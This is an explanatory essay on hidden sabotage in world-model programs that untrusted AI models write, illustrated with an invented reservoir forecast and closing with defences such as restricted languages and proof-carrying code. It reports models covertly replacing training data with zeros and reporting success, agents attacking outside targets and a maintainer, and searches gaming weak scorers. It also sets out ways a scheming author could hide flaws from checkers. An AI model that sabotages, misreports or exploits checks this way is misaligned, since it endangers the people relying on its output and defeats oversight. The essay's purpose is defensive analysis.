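# Hidden sabotage in theories that untrusted AI models write as code

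## Theories written as programs, and how one can mislead

An executable theory is a hypothesis about how some part of the world works, written as a program whose output is the prediction. Engineers and scientists have long written such programs by hand to forecast floods or the spread of a disease. More recently, researchers have begun to let large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, write them from recorded observations. Anyone who receives such a program can run it on cases they choose, compare the results with data, and read the lines that produced a given figure. *Code World Model* (2026) briefly reviews this work and describes rules in this form as "inspectable, testable, and revisable".

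Some proposals for safer AI build on these qualities. An AI that understands some part of the world better than people do would express its understanding as programs, and people would decide what to do with them. The weak point is the author model, the AI model that writes the candidate programs. It may be scheming, that is, pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to do the assigned task. A program from such a model can run without errors, fit all the available data, and still mislead the person who relies on it.

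### What a code world model contains

The executable theories that LLMs write today are mostly code world models, which are programs that compute an environment's next state from its current state and an action. Many of the published examples describe games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) lists five functions that are enough for a game in which nothing is hidden from the players. The right-hand column below gives their counterparts for a reservoir behind a dam.

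| Function | Result in a game | Result for a reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| `initial_state` | the opening position | today's stored water and snow |
| `legal_actions` | the moves open to the player | the releases that the gates can deliver |
| `apply_action` | the position after a move | tomorrow's stored water and snow |
| `is_terminal` | whether the game is over | whether the forecast period has ended |
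| `returns` | each player's payoff | a score, such as a penalty for exceeding a safe level |

A planner, an ordinary search program, calls these functions to simulate long sequences of moves. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the planner never checks the real game while it searches, so a mistake in `apply_action` directly affects which move it chooses.

A code world model in Aguilar Martín's sense is a piece of code that predicts what a world will do. *CWM* (2025) presents a different kind of system that is also called Code World Model, an LLM with 32 billion parameters trained to predict what code will do.

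*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes how an LLM writes such a program, building on two 2024 systems, WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS. The agent first plays a few games at random and records every state, move and reward. The LLM (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) then receives the rules in plain English, five of these records, and a list of empty functions to fill in. Each recorded step becomes a unit test, which checks whether the program, given the same position and move, returns the position that actually followed, with the same rewards and legal moves. When a test fails, the LLM receives the error message and rewrites the code. The share of tests passed is the program's transition accuracy, and repair continues until it reaches 1.0 or the budget of LLM calls runs out. In the version Lehrach and colleagues prefer, the search keeps several candidate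 programs, and the next one to repair is usually one that is already accurate or has had few repairs. Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, took about four calls. Gin rummy used all 500, and the resulting programs still got about a quarter of new transitions wrong.

Other groups vary the loop. *Tycho* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. After each edit, the LLM sees the first point where its program's prediction differs from the recorded game, and corrects the program there. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, also repeatedly prompts the LLM to replace special cases with simpler shared rules. His system runs a plan in the program and the real game side by side and stops at the first mismatch.

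### A program for a reservoir

Suppose that a dam operator wants to know tomorrow's stored water for any setting of the gates, and approves a setting only if the predicted storage stays below a safe limit. Next storage equals present storage plus inflow minus release, and inflow comes from rain and melting snow. The core of the program fits in a few lines:

```python
def next_state(storage, snow, rain, temp, release):
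    melt = min(snow, 4 * max(temp, 0))     # millimetres of water
    inflow = 0.5 * (0.75 * rain + melt)    # million cubic metres
    return storage + inflow - release, snow - melt
```

Storage and release are in millions of cubic metres. Snow, rain and melt are in millimetres of water over the whole catchment, the land that drains into the reservoir. Three quarters of the rain reaches the reservoir, each degree above freezing melts 4 millimetres a day, and one millimetre over the catchment adds half a million cubic metres. The hydrology is much cruder than a real operator would use, and all the numbers are invented.

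Suppose the reservoir holds 150 million cubic metres of water and a deep snowpack holds another 300 millimetres. The forecast is 80 millimetres of rain at 5 degrees, and the operator plans to release 5 million cubic metres that day. The program adds 30 million for rain and 10 million for snowmelt, subtracts the release, and returns a storage of 185 million. This is below the safe limit of 200 million, so the operator approves the release.

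Experience with board games may lead people to overestimate a program like this one, because board games are discrete and water is continuous. *Agent2World* (2025) compares several ways of having LLMs write simulation code, using a benchmark of 18 control environments. Every method did better in discrete settings than in continuous ones.

### Faithful by construction

The operator could skip the program and ask an LLM directly how high the water will be. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, distinguishes these two approaches. When the operator asks directly, the LLM itself is the world model, and the prediction comes from its forward pass, the arithmetic that turns a prompt into the next word. When the LLM writes a program instead, the world model is the code together with the machine that runs it.

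Asked directly, the LLM might answer 185 and explain that the snow will melt slowly. The same network produces both the figure and the explanation. The explanation may describe how the LLM reached the figure, or it may be a plausible story that played no part in producing it, and the operator cannot tell which by reading it. Deleting the sentence about snow leaves the figure unchanged, whereas deleting the melt term from the program lowers the prediction from 185 to 175. The program contains no second, hidden calculation that could have produced 185 for other reasons. In this sense it is faithful by construction, because the stated theory is itself the computation that produces the prediction.

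This is a real gain, but it covers only what the computer executes. Lehrach and colleagues tell their LLM to write comments explaining the code, but the computer skips comments, so they are no more trustworthy than the LLM's spoken explanation. Similarly, a variable named `melt` holds the melt only if its formula computes the melt. A faithful theory can also be unreadable. No person could follow a program made of ten thousand fitted numbers, even if every number were part of the computation. The reason the LLM wrote this program rather than another also remains hidden, because that choice came out of a forward pass.

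Faithfulness also doesn't make a theory true. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write programs that simulate old Atari games and expose the rules behind each transition. On the maze game *Montezuma's Revenge*, they compared the program with the real game after holding the chosen action for eight frames. The two put the player in exactly the same place 48.7% of the time. This was a large advance on an earlier system, PoE-World, which scored 0.3% in the same set-up, but the program still misplaced the player more often than not, even though anyone could read its rules.

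A program can also leave out a rule even though everything it contains is correct. For the card game Hand of war, Lehrach and colleagues obtained programs that passed every test built from the recorded games but got about 2% of new transitions wrong. A reader can see which rules such a program contains, but to notice a missing one, they have to know from another source that it should be there.

Rodionov points out that when an agent has seen only a few transitions, many world models may be consistent with them. The repair loop of Lehrach and colleagues ends once a program passes all its tests, and it does not require finding other programs that would also pass. The instructions in *Tycho* partly address this. While the goal of a game is uncertain, the agent is to keep competing hypotheses about how a level ends, along with the probe that would separate them. A cooperative author model can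 follow that instruction, but a scheming one may have a reason to drop a hypothesis quietly, and the program it hands over will not show the omission.

### The Scientist AI proposal

The choice among theories is central to the best-known safety proposal in this area. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. It would have two parts. A world model would generate causal theories to explain the observed data, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

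The world model does not settle on one theory. It spreads its belief over many, and the weight of each is its posterior, the probability of the theory after the data have been taken into account. Bengio and colleagues describe the posterior in words; in symbols it is

P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−L) × P(data | theory),

where L is the length of the theory in bits. Every additional bit halves a theory's starting weight, so that of two theories that fit the data equally well the shorter one counts for more. To answer a question, the ideal inference machine takes each theory's prediction, multiplies it by that theory's posterior, and adds up the results. Nobody can carry out this sum over all possible theories, so Bengio and colleagues propose to train a neural network to approximate it.

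They give a safety reason for averaging. If two explanations fit the data equally well and one predicts that an action will cause harm, the system should report the probability of harm averaged over both explanations. Relying on just one would be arbitrary and make the system overconfident. Ordinary neural network training permits this, because a network that assigns all its probability to one good explanation scores as well as one that spreads it over several.

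Bengio and colleagues write that the theories in their proposal consist of logical statements, "expressed either in natural language or using a formal language". A programming language is one of many candidates, so theories can be programs but don't have to be. Even if every theory were a program, faithfulness by construction would cover only each theory's own predictions. The user gets a probability from the inference machine, and Bengio and colleagues expect its quick answers to remain generally uninterpretable, although a user could ask for increasingly detailed explanations. They also allow that a theory might, as a last resort, consist of the parameters of a trained predictor, which would be faithful but which hardly anyone could read.

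Much of the case for the long-term design's safety rests on the theory generator having no goals of its own, which cannot be assumed of an untrusted model. Bengio and colleagues warn of a similar danger if people used an untrusted AI agent to help design a future superintelligence, since it might propose code with back doors that they could not detect. One response, taken up in work from 2026, is to separate the component that proposes theories from the estimator that assigns them probabilities. But the estimator can only weigh the theories it receives. In the original proposal, good theories can be missing even without sabotage. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for them to a visually impaired person looking for all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter, who can never be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot.

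### Three ways to understate a flood

Suppose the author model is trying to get the operator to approve a gate setting that will let the reservoir overfill. It cannot falsify the sum, because a comparison with the gauge records would expose a program that fails on ordinary days, but it can still mislead her about a particular kind of day. Suppose also that heavy rain on deep snow triples the melt in this invented catchment, from 20 to 60 millimetres on the day described above. Melt then adds 30 million cubic metres instead of the 10 million in the printed program, and the storage reaches 205 million, above the limit.

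The author can bring the forecast back down by adding a false rule to a program that includes the fast melt. Under this rule, when heavy rain falls on deep snow, only a third of the usual runoff from rain reaches the reservoir. Rain then contributes 10 million cubic metres instead of 30 million, and the program returns 185. The rule does nothing on all other days. It is a rare branch, a part of the program that runs only under conditions seldom met in the test data. But the rule is still in the program's text, so a checker who reads it can ask what evidence supports it.

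A program can also mislead by leaving out a true rule. The program printed earlier has no rule for fast melt, so it returns the same 185 for the dangerous day. Every line is correct for ordinary weather, so a checker finds nothing in the code to strike out or question. Her reason to suspect it has to come from elsewhere, such as a hydrologist, a flood in another valley, or a second author.

The author can also withhold a rival theory. This example no longer assumes that anyone knows how fast the snow melts. The gauge records contain no day of heavy rain on deep snow, and the author has written two programs that fit them equally well and, to keep the arithmetic simple, are equally long. The first makes melt depend only on temperature and predicts 185, while the second also includes rain and predicts 205. Each deserves half the weight, so the probability of exceeding the limit is one half,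 and no sensible operator would approve the setting. If the author submits only the first program, an estimator with no other theory to weigh computes a probability of zero.

When the author withholds a rival theory, the operator may receive exactly the same program as when the author leaves out a known rule. The two cases differ in what the evidence supports. If a known rule is missing, the program is false, and the author had the means to know that. But a program may turn out to be right even though its author withheld a rival, and the author then deceives the operator by presenting an open question as settled. Even a careful reading of the program cannot reveal either deception, since only the false rule, among the three methods, leaves a suspicious line in the text.

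### Sabotage and error

The program that omits fast melt could also come from an honest author whose data included no days of fast melt. Adding a flaw or leaving out a truth is sabotage if the author did it on purpose, and an error otherwise. Both can produce the same text, so no one can tell them apart by inspecting the program alone.

Omissions of this sort do occur without sabotage. Aguilar Martín added a tie-break rule to a small board game and left it out of the instructions he gave an LLM. The LLM wrote a program without the rule. The program could pass its acceptance test, the comparison with data that a program must pass before use, and then lose systematically in play. In his experiments, the LLMs correctly encoded the rules they had been told but failed to infer the omitted one from examples, even when he chose examples that showed it.

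A saboteur can choose where the error lies. Suppose two reservoir programs are each 99.9% accurate, wrong on one day in a thousand, and two days in that thousand are dangerous (these numbers are again invented). If one program's error falls on a random day, the chance that it hits a dangerous day is 1 in 500. Most likely it misjudges a drizzle over a half-empty reservoir and nobody notices. If the author of the other program picks the day, the chance is practically 1. The saboteur also chooses the direction of the error. An honest author may overstate a flood as easily as understate it, and overstating it means that some water is released unnecessarily.

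The contrast is overstated in one respect, because honest errors are not random either. They are more common where data are sparse or the rules are complicated. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that their gin rummy programs failed because scoring has several interlocking stages. Dangerous weather is rare, so a record of ordinary years will contain little of it, and an honest author is most likely to go wrong in the conditions that a saboteur would pick. The true ratio is therefore well below 500, though no source gives a figure.

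The operator therefore does not need to prove intent before rejecting a program. If it understates the flood, it is unfit for use, whatever its author intended. Intent matters more when a program has passed its tests. A thousand correct predictions on ordinary days are fair evidence that a program is reliable if its mistakes could have fallen on any day, but much weaker evidence if its author could choose the day it fails.

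## How likely an AI author is to sabotage a theory

Before the operator reads or tests the reservoir program, she needs to estimate how likely it is that its author sabotaged it. This depends partly on whether current models can write a subtly wrong program, but more on whether they do such things without being told to. A count of sabotaged scientific theories would help her most, but the closest reports, from 2026, describe other kinds of work, most of it simulated.

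There is little doubt that AI models are able to sabotage a theory. They already write subtly wrong programs by accident, such as the card-game programs that passed every recorded test but got new positions wrong. They can also do so on request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable public model, reports that when testers told Astra to carry out sabotage tasks, it sometimes did so without alerting OpenAI's monitors. How often human reviewers notice such flaws is a separate question. A low starting probability of sabotage therefore has to be based on what models tend to do, since they have the skill.

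### Sabotage that nobody requested

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports tests for harmful behaviour in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent of a fictional project at an AI company. The team planned a training run that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. In the invented project history, Gemini had objected twice, and the project leader had overruled it and restricted its posting rights. Gemini then put zeros in place of the data that specified what to remove. The run finished normally but left the model effectively unchanged, and Gemini reported a routine success. It admitted the substitution only when the project leader asked directly whether the run had used the approved data.

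Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. One of these models, GPT-5.5, also classified all the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did so in their 200 runs, although many interfered openly, for example by putting the job on hold and telling the team.

Gemini's rate of 11 in 20 would be a poor estimate of how often a model would sabotage a reservoir program. Lynch and colleagues found the scenario by trying many variations, partly on Gemini, and they warn against ranking models by the results. The scenario also gave the model something to object to, and a request for a flood forecast gives it little. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. The counts of zero are weak evidence too, because a model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate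 of up to 16%, by the type of confidence interval that Lynch and colleagues use.

OpenAI tested Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a much larger sample of ordinary programming work, 54,218 past tasks from employees' use of its coding agent, Codex. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had each model write a new one, while another model simulated the tool responses. OpenAI's monitor then rated the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither model received a flag at level 4, the nearest equivalent of scheming, which means that the action belongs to a broader misaligned plan.

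The monitor flagged no such plans in 54,218 tasks. If it can recognize every such plan, the rate is below about 1 in 18,000, with 95% confidence. But the monitor judges mainly by the reasoning the model writes before it acts, and OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The monitor may therefore miss the cases that matter to the operator.

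Two outside bodies tested Astra on simulated research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted, but cautioned that its tests cover a narrow range of behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave the models a data-labelling task. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. The labelling results are the closest of these to theory writing, since an honest author who fits a theory to false labels will get a false theory. Apollo does not regard Astra's low rate as substantial evidence about its alignment. Apollo had three days for the work, and Astra wrote that it was being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting.

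### What the developers conclude

OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned than Sol, but says that a test without failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a sceptical commentary, disputes that all the improved behaviour is good news. A model that had only become better at recognizing tests could show the same improvement.

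Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) rates the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, on tests that found no coherent dangerous goals, and on the claim that the model could not have undermined those tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), with access to unpublished evidence from Anthropic.

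The ratings for later models are similar but not constant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 calls the alignment risk very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties compared with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model whose risk Anthropic had also rated very low.

These ratings do not give the operator a probability of sabotage. Anthropic's reports assess whether a model's actions could contribute to a catastrophe, and a single false flood forecast could be a disaster for one valley without affecting that judgement. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* disputes how much confidence the methods support, because the evaluating models come largely from the same family as the model they evaluate and their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It does not claim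 that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

Some AI agents overstepped real limits in 2026. That summer, OpenAI agents working on very difficult hacking exercises attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lynch and colleagues mention another agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to try to make him reverse the decision.

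Both incidents are weak evidence about hidden flaws in theories, though the second may be uncomfortable for anyone who has to reject an AI's program. OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively. An overeager agent does too much while trying to finish its assignment, which is different from defeating the assignment while appearing to finish it. The attack on the maintainer was also public, whereas a false rule in a forecasting program works only as long as nobody notices it.

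The AISI's simulated hacking exercises support the same conclusion. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A model with a hidden aim of its own would have less reason to respond to clearer instructions.

### Programs that exploit their scorer

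An AI author can produce a misleading program while aiming only for a good score. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) treats this as distinct from sabotage and leaves out "test-hardcoding", writing code to pass particular tests without solving the underlying problem. The distinction matters less to the operator, because either kind of program can understate a flood.

The problem arises when people let a search choose the program. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has Gemini models rewrite a program many times, scores each version automatically, and builds on the versions that score well. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the target of such a search as

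p* = arg max V(p),

where V(p) is the score of program p, and p* is the program with the highest score. If the scorer is reliable, a high score is strong evidence that the program is good. Otherwise the search looks just as hard for faults in the scorer as for real improvements, since both raise V.

People who have used AlphaEvolve describe this first-hand. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) lists designing scorers that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" among the tasks left to the mathematician. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose because the scorer checked only at separate points that something was positive, when it had to be positive everywhere. Others arose because the scorer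 relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

A small invented example shows how the gap between points can be exploited. Suppose the task is to find a curve on the interval from 0 to 1 that never falls below zero and has the lowest possible average height. The right answer is the flat line at zero. The scorer checks the curve only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The curve

f(x) = −sin²(100πx)

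is exactly zero at every one of these points, so it passes. Halfway between them it falls to −1, and its average is −½. The scorer therefore ranks an invalid curve above the best valid one. The program that draws this curve needs no hidden aim, and the search keeps it because it scores well.

The same can happen to the reservoir program. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gauge cannot read above 195 million cubic metres, so the record shows 195 on the few days when the water stood higher. An accurate program that predicts 205 for one of those days loses points, and a program that caps every prediction at 195 scores higher because it matches the record. The capped program will never predict that storage exceeds the safe limit of 200 million, so the operator will approve every gate setting.

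Search also makes rare flaws more likely to appear in the result. Suppose, for illustration, that one rewrite in a thousand happens to exploit a fault in the scorer. A program written in one attempt then has a 0.1% chance of doing so. Over 500 independent rewrites, the number of LLM calls used for the gin rummy programs, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. If that rewrite outscores the others, the search keeps it. Real rewrites are not independent, since each builds on earlier ones.

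Exploited scorers probably cause more misleading programs than sabotage does. The mathematicians ran into them during normal work, while the clearest cases of covert sabotage come from scenarios that researchers designed to bring it out. A checker who knows that a search selected the program should therefore examine the scorer before speculating about the author's motives.

### An author with no stake in the outcome

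Yoshua Bengio, who leads the Scientist AI proposal, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the danger comes from two stages of training that give current models goals nobody specified. Models first learn to imitate human text, and in doing so they pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for results or for answers that people approve of. He concedes that nobody can be sure companies' current attempts to correct this will fail.

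LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, argues that a different kind of training would make a scheming predictor very unlikely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this training consequence-invariant. It never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. If the predictor forecasts a flood and the operator opens the gates, training does not score the predictor on whether the valley stayed dry. The later gauge readings may go into the dataset for a future model, but they cannot affect the current training run.

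Training involves chance, so the same procedure could produce many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set threshold, compared with giving no predictions at all. The comparison includes a guardrail, a separate check that withholds any prediction it estimates to be too risky. They group the possible predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the honest posterior. The bound is

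P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, so it cannot exceed C_bad × R_shell either. With invented values of one in a million for R_shell and 100 for C_bad, the bound is one in ten thousand. If C_bad were a million, the bound would be 1, which holds for any probability.

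Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because the harms they consider require many errors that fit together. They imagine a predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies for each user, always in the dangerous direction. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^−20000. The figure is only illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. They argue that C_bad should also be small because nothing in the training signal points towards the dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident.

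LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The limit on C_bad is one of these assumptions, and nobody can compute either factor directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

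The bound also covers only hidden goals that arise within the predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It also does not apply to a conventional LLM that writes theories for the predictor to weigh. Honesty here means agreement with the posterior, which can be wrong. If the records come from a stuck gauge and nothing else in the data reveals the fault, an honest predictor may still understate the flood.

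The argument about coordinated errors has a further weakness when the theory is a program. A neural network that wrongly judges ten thousand separate situations to be safe must make ten thousand errors that happen to agree. In a program, one line of code with a false rule about heavy rain on deep snow produces the same error on every day that meets the condition, and one such day may be enough for a flood. So a checker who accepts the argument for the predictor still cannot simply apply the same numbers to a program.

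### A starting range

For an AI author trained by reinforcement on outcomes, as today's leading LLMs are, a defensible estimate of the probability that a given program contains sabotage is 0.1% to 15%. The lower end is close to the rate at which Astra falsified research labels without instruction. The upper end is roughly the highest rate consistent with 20 clean runs in the scenario of Lynch and colleagues. Neither figure was measured on theory writing, and another careful checker could choose somewhat different ones.

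The upper end of the estimate should rise towards one half if the author has objected to the purpose of the work, or if the same model has sabotaged similar work in tests, because the 11 runs in 20 then become relevant. The estimate should also be higher when the stakes are high, because the rates above are averages over many tasks, and a scheming author can behave well on most of them and sabotage only the program that controls the gates.

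No one has measured how often an AI author trained as LawZero proposes would sabotage a theory. A checker who finds the argument persuasive might lower the upper end of her estimate to 1% or 2%, but she has no reason to change it if she doubts that the argument applies to programs. If the operator would make the same decision at both ends of her range, she does not need a more precise estimate.

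## Setting the form and the proofs a program must come with

The operator has the most influence over a program before it is written. She may not know whether her author model is scheming, but she can decide in advance what form the program must take and what the author must prove about it. If a program fails these conditions, she sends it back and keeps running the dam by her existing methods until she receives one that meets them.

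### Restrictions on the form of the program

A program with access to files, the network or the clock can predict one storage level during the tests and another in use, for the same weather and gate setting. The operator could then learn little about the spring from tests in autumn. She therefore first requires that the prediction depend only on inputs that the program declares. She can enforce this by running the program in isolation or, better, by choosing a language that has no commands for files, network or time. This is less convenient, because someone has to pass in each new gauge reading. If melt varies with the season, the date must be a declared input, and she can then test the same storm in January and in May.

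Theories that involve chance need a further condition, which is that the operator fixes the seed. The seed is the starting number that a program's formula turns into a long series of numbers to simulate chance. The same seed always produces the same series, so anyone can repeat a run and get the same forecast. The operator should choose the seed after the author delivers the program. She should also repeat the forecast with many seeds, which takes computing time, because each seed shows only one possible course of the weather.

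The program must also finish. A language in which every loop has a fixed maximum number of rounds guarantees this, so the program cannot run on without returning anything on the day of the flood. The limit also means that calculations that repeat until the result settles must stop at the maximum, whether or not it has settled. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest a filter that replaces any unacceptable output of an AI model with a prepared, acceptable one. A storage forecast has no harmless substitute, because any figure might lead the operator to approve a gate setting, so a program that reaches its maximum should return no forecast.

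The operator can go further and prescribe a small domain language that offers only the operations reservoir theories need, such as arithmetic, comparisons and named stores of water. An author cannot write most kinds of misbehaviour in such a language, but it may also be unable to write some true theories. If the language cannot make today's melt depend on the rain of the past three days, an honest author has to leave that effect out, and the program then has the same kind of gap as a sabotaged one. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) describes a similar loss for AI agents. An agent whose monitor is written in a restricted logic gives up every decision that the logic cannot express. The operator can ask the author to list the effects it wanted to include and could not. A scheming author may keep the list short,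 but a hydrologist can look into each entry.

In the small language, every quantity should have a name and a physical unit, so that the computer rejects a program that adds millimetres to cubic metres. The factor 0.5 in the printed program then becomes 0.5 million cubic metres per millimetre, which corresponds to a catchment of 500 square kilometres, and the operator can compare that area with a map. Checking units doesn't catch a wrong number that has the right units. The false rule from the earlier example would pass, because it cuts runoff to a third and a fraction has no unit. Formulas fitted to data are also awkward to write this way, because their constants often need units that don't correspond to anything that can be measured separately.

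A large neural network could meet nearly all of these conditions. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always finishes. It also needs no files or clock. But if the author embeds one in the program, the operator again has a forecast she cannot follow, and a large table of fitted numbers has the same effect. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up each answer in a huge table of unknown origin. It passes 120 tests. The only theory of this program is the table itself, so nobody can prove anything general about it, and the tests are evidence about those 120 multiplications alone. Worden argues that the same is true of large neural networks, since their only complete description is a list of billions of connection weights.

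The operator should therefore ban large tables and embedded networks, which she can do by limiting the number of constants in a program. (A penalty on total program length is a separate tool, for choosing among programs that meet the conditions.) The author may still use a neural network to discover a rule, as long as it delivers the rule. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that studied a network trained to add and produced Python code for the network's algorithm. The researchers then proved in Dafny, a language for verifying programs, that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example.

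For harder subjects, the ban may reduce accuracy. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library, doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. An operator who accepts slightly worse forecasts on ordinary days gets a program whose behaviour in a flood she can examine. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse the forecasts are, which she can measure by running a neural network for comparison without letting it control the gates.

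### Why no verifier works for every program

All these conditions concern the text of the program, and a simple scan can enforce most of them. The operator would prefer a verifier that can determine whether any given program ever understates a flood. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, rules this out. If all possible programs are numbered, φₓ is the function that program x computes, and P is any property that some computable functions have and others lack, then no algorithm can correctly decide, for every x, whether φₓ has P.

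Melo and colleagues explain the reason with a program that makes any verdict about it wrong. Suppose a perfect verifier existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the verifier on the program's own text. If the verdict is that the program never understates a flood, the program understates one. If the verdict is that it sometimes does, the program predicts every flood correctly. The verdict is wrong either way, so a perfect verifier cannot exist.

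The theorem covers only what programs do. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 internal states, remain decidable, so the operator can enforce a limit on constants or a ban on network commands on every program. The theorem also doesn't make any particular program impossible to verify. For example, a program that predicts a flood every day clearly never understates one. A practical verifier may leave some cases undecided, and if the operator rejects those, she will lose some good programs without accepting any bad ones.

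Real computers have finite memory, so one could in principle run a program on every possible input. Melo and colleagues count 2^L cases for an input of L bits and suggest that about 2^80 is a tractable amount of work. Five 32-bit inputs already make 2^160 cases. The operator can reduce the number by accepting only whole-number inputs. Suppose inflow depends on snow from 0 to 500 millimetres, rain from 0 to 200 millimetres and temperature from −20 to 30 degrees. There are then 501 × 201 × 51 combinations, or about 5.1 million, and an ordinary computer can run a short formula on all of them within minutes. The program must then reject any value between whole numbers. Otherwise a fault could lie between the tested points, as it did with the curve that fell below zero at the points the scorer did not check.

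Even this complete run only checks the program against a property that the operator wrote down, because nobody has measured the true inflow for 5.1 million kinds of weather.

Programs with more inputs need other methods. One is to restrict the language until every program in it has the desired property. Melo and colleagues propose starting from a finite set of parts proven to have the property and allowing only combinations that preserve it, so that any program built this way has it too, whatever its size. They make the same case in the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Gumbau Mezquita objects that a guarantee for one finite system doesn't carry over to the system after it modifies itself. This matters for the general AI that both works discuss, but the reservoir program doesn't rewrite itself, and the operator can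 treat every new version from the author as a new program.

### Programs that carry their own proofs

The other method, proof-carrying code, allows a richer language and gives the hard work to the author model. Each program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) traces the idea to George Necula's 1998 thesis. In the reservoir case, the operator first writes the specification, a precise statement about the program's outputs. The author model then delivers a program and a proof. A proof checker, a small program that the operator trusts, confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic and that the last step is the operator's statement about this program.

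Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy, so the proof checker can be short. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts its length at a few hundred lines of human-written code. People then have to understand those lines but not the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that an AI cannot prove a mathematical falsehood, however intelligent it is, so people can validate its proofs without knowing whether it is aligned with their interests. They would demand such proofs even from systems that nobody can interpret. Since a proof from a scheming author is as good as one from an honest author, the operator's estimate of the probability of sabotage matters only for what the proof leaves out.

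The specification therefore has to come from the operator. Tegmark and Omohundro also want humans to keep control of this step, with AI helping to make sure that nothing is missing. If the program's author proves a property "for every valid input" and also defines which inputs are valid, the definition might stop at 50 millimetres of rain. The proof would then be correct but wouldn't cover a day with 80. The operator should write out the full statement, including the range of inputs, and have the proof checker list every assumption the proof uses.

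Requiring proofs also hinders honest authors. Gumbau Mezquita observes that a system under this rule cannot carry out safe actions whose proofs exceed the allowed complexity. Similarly, the operator will reject some true theories because their authors could not prove the required property in a form her proof checker accepts.

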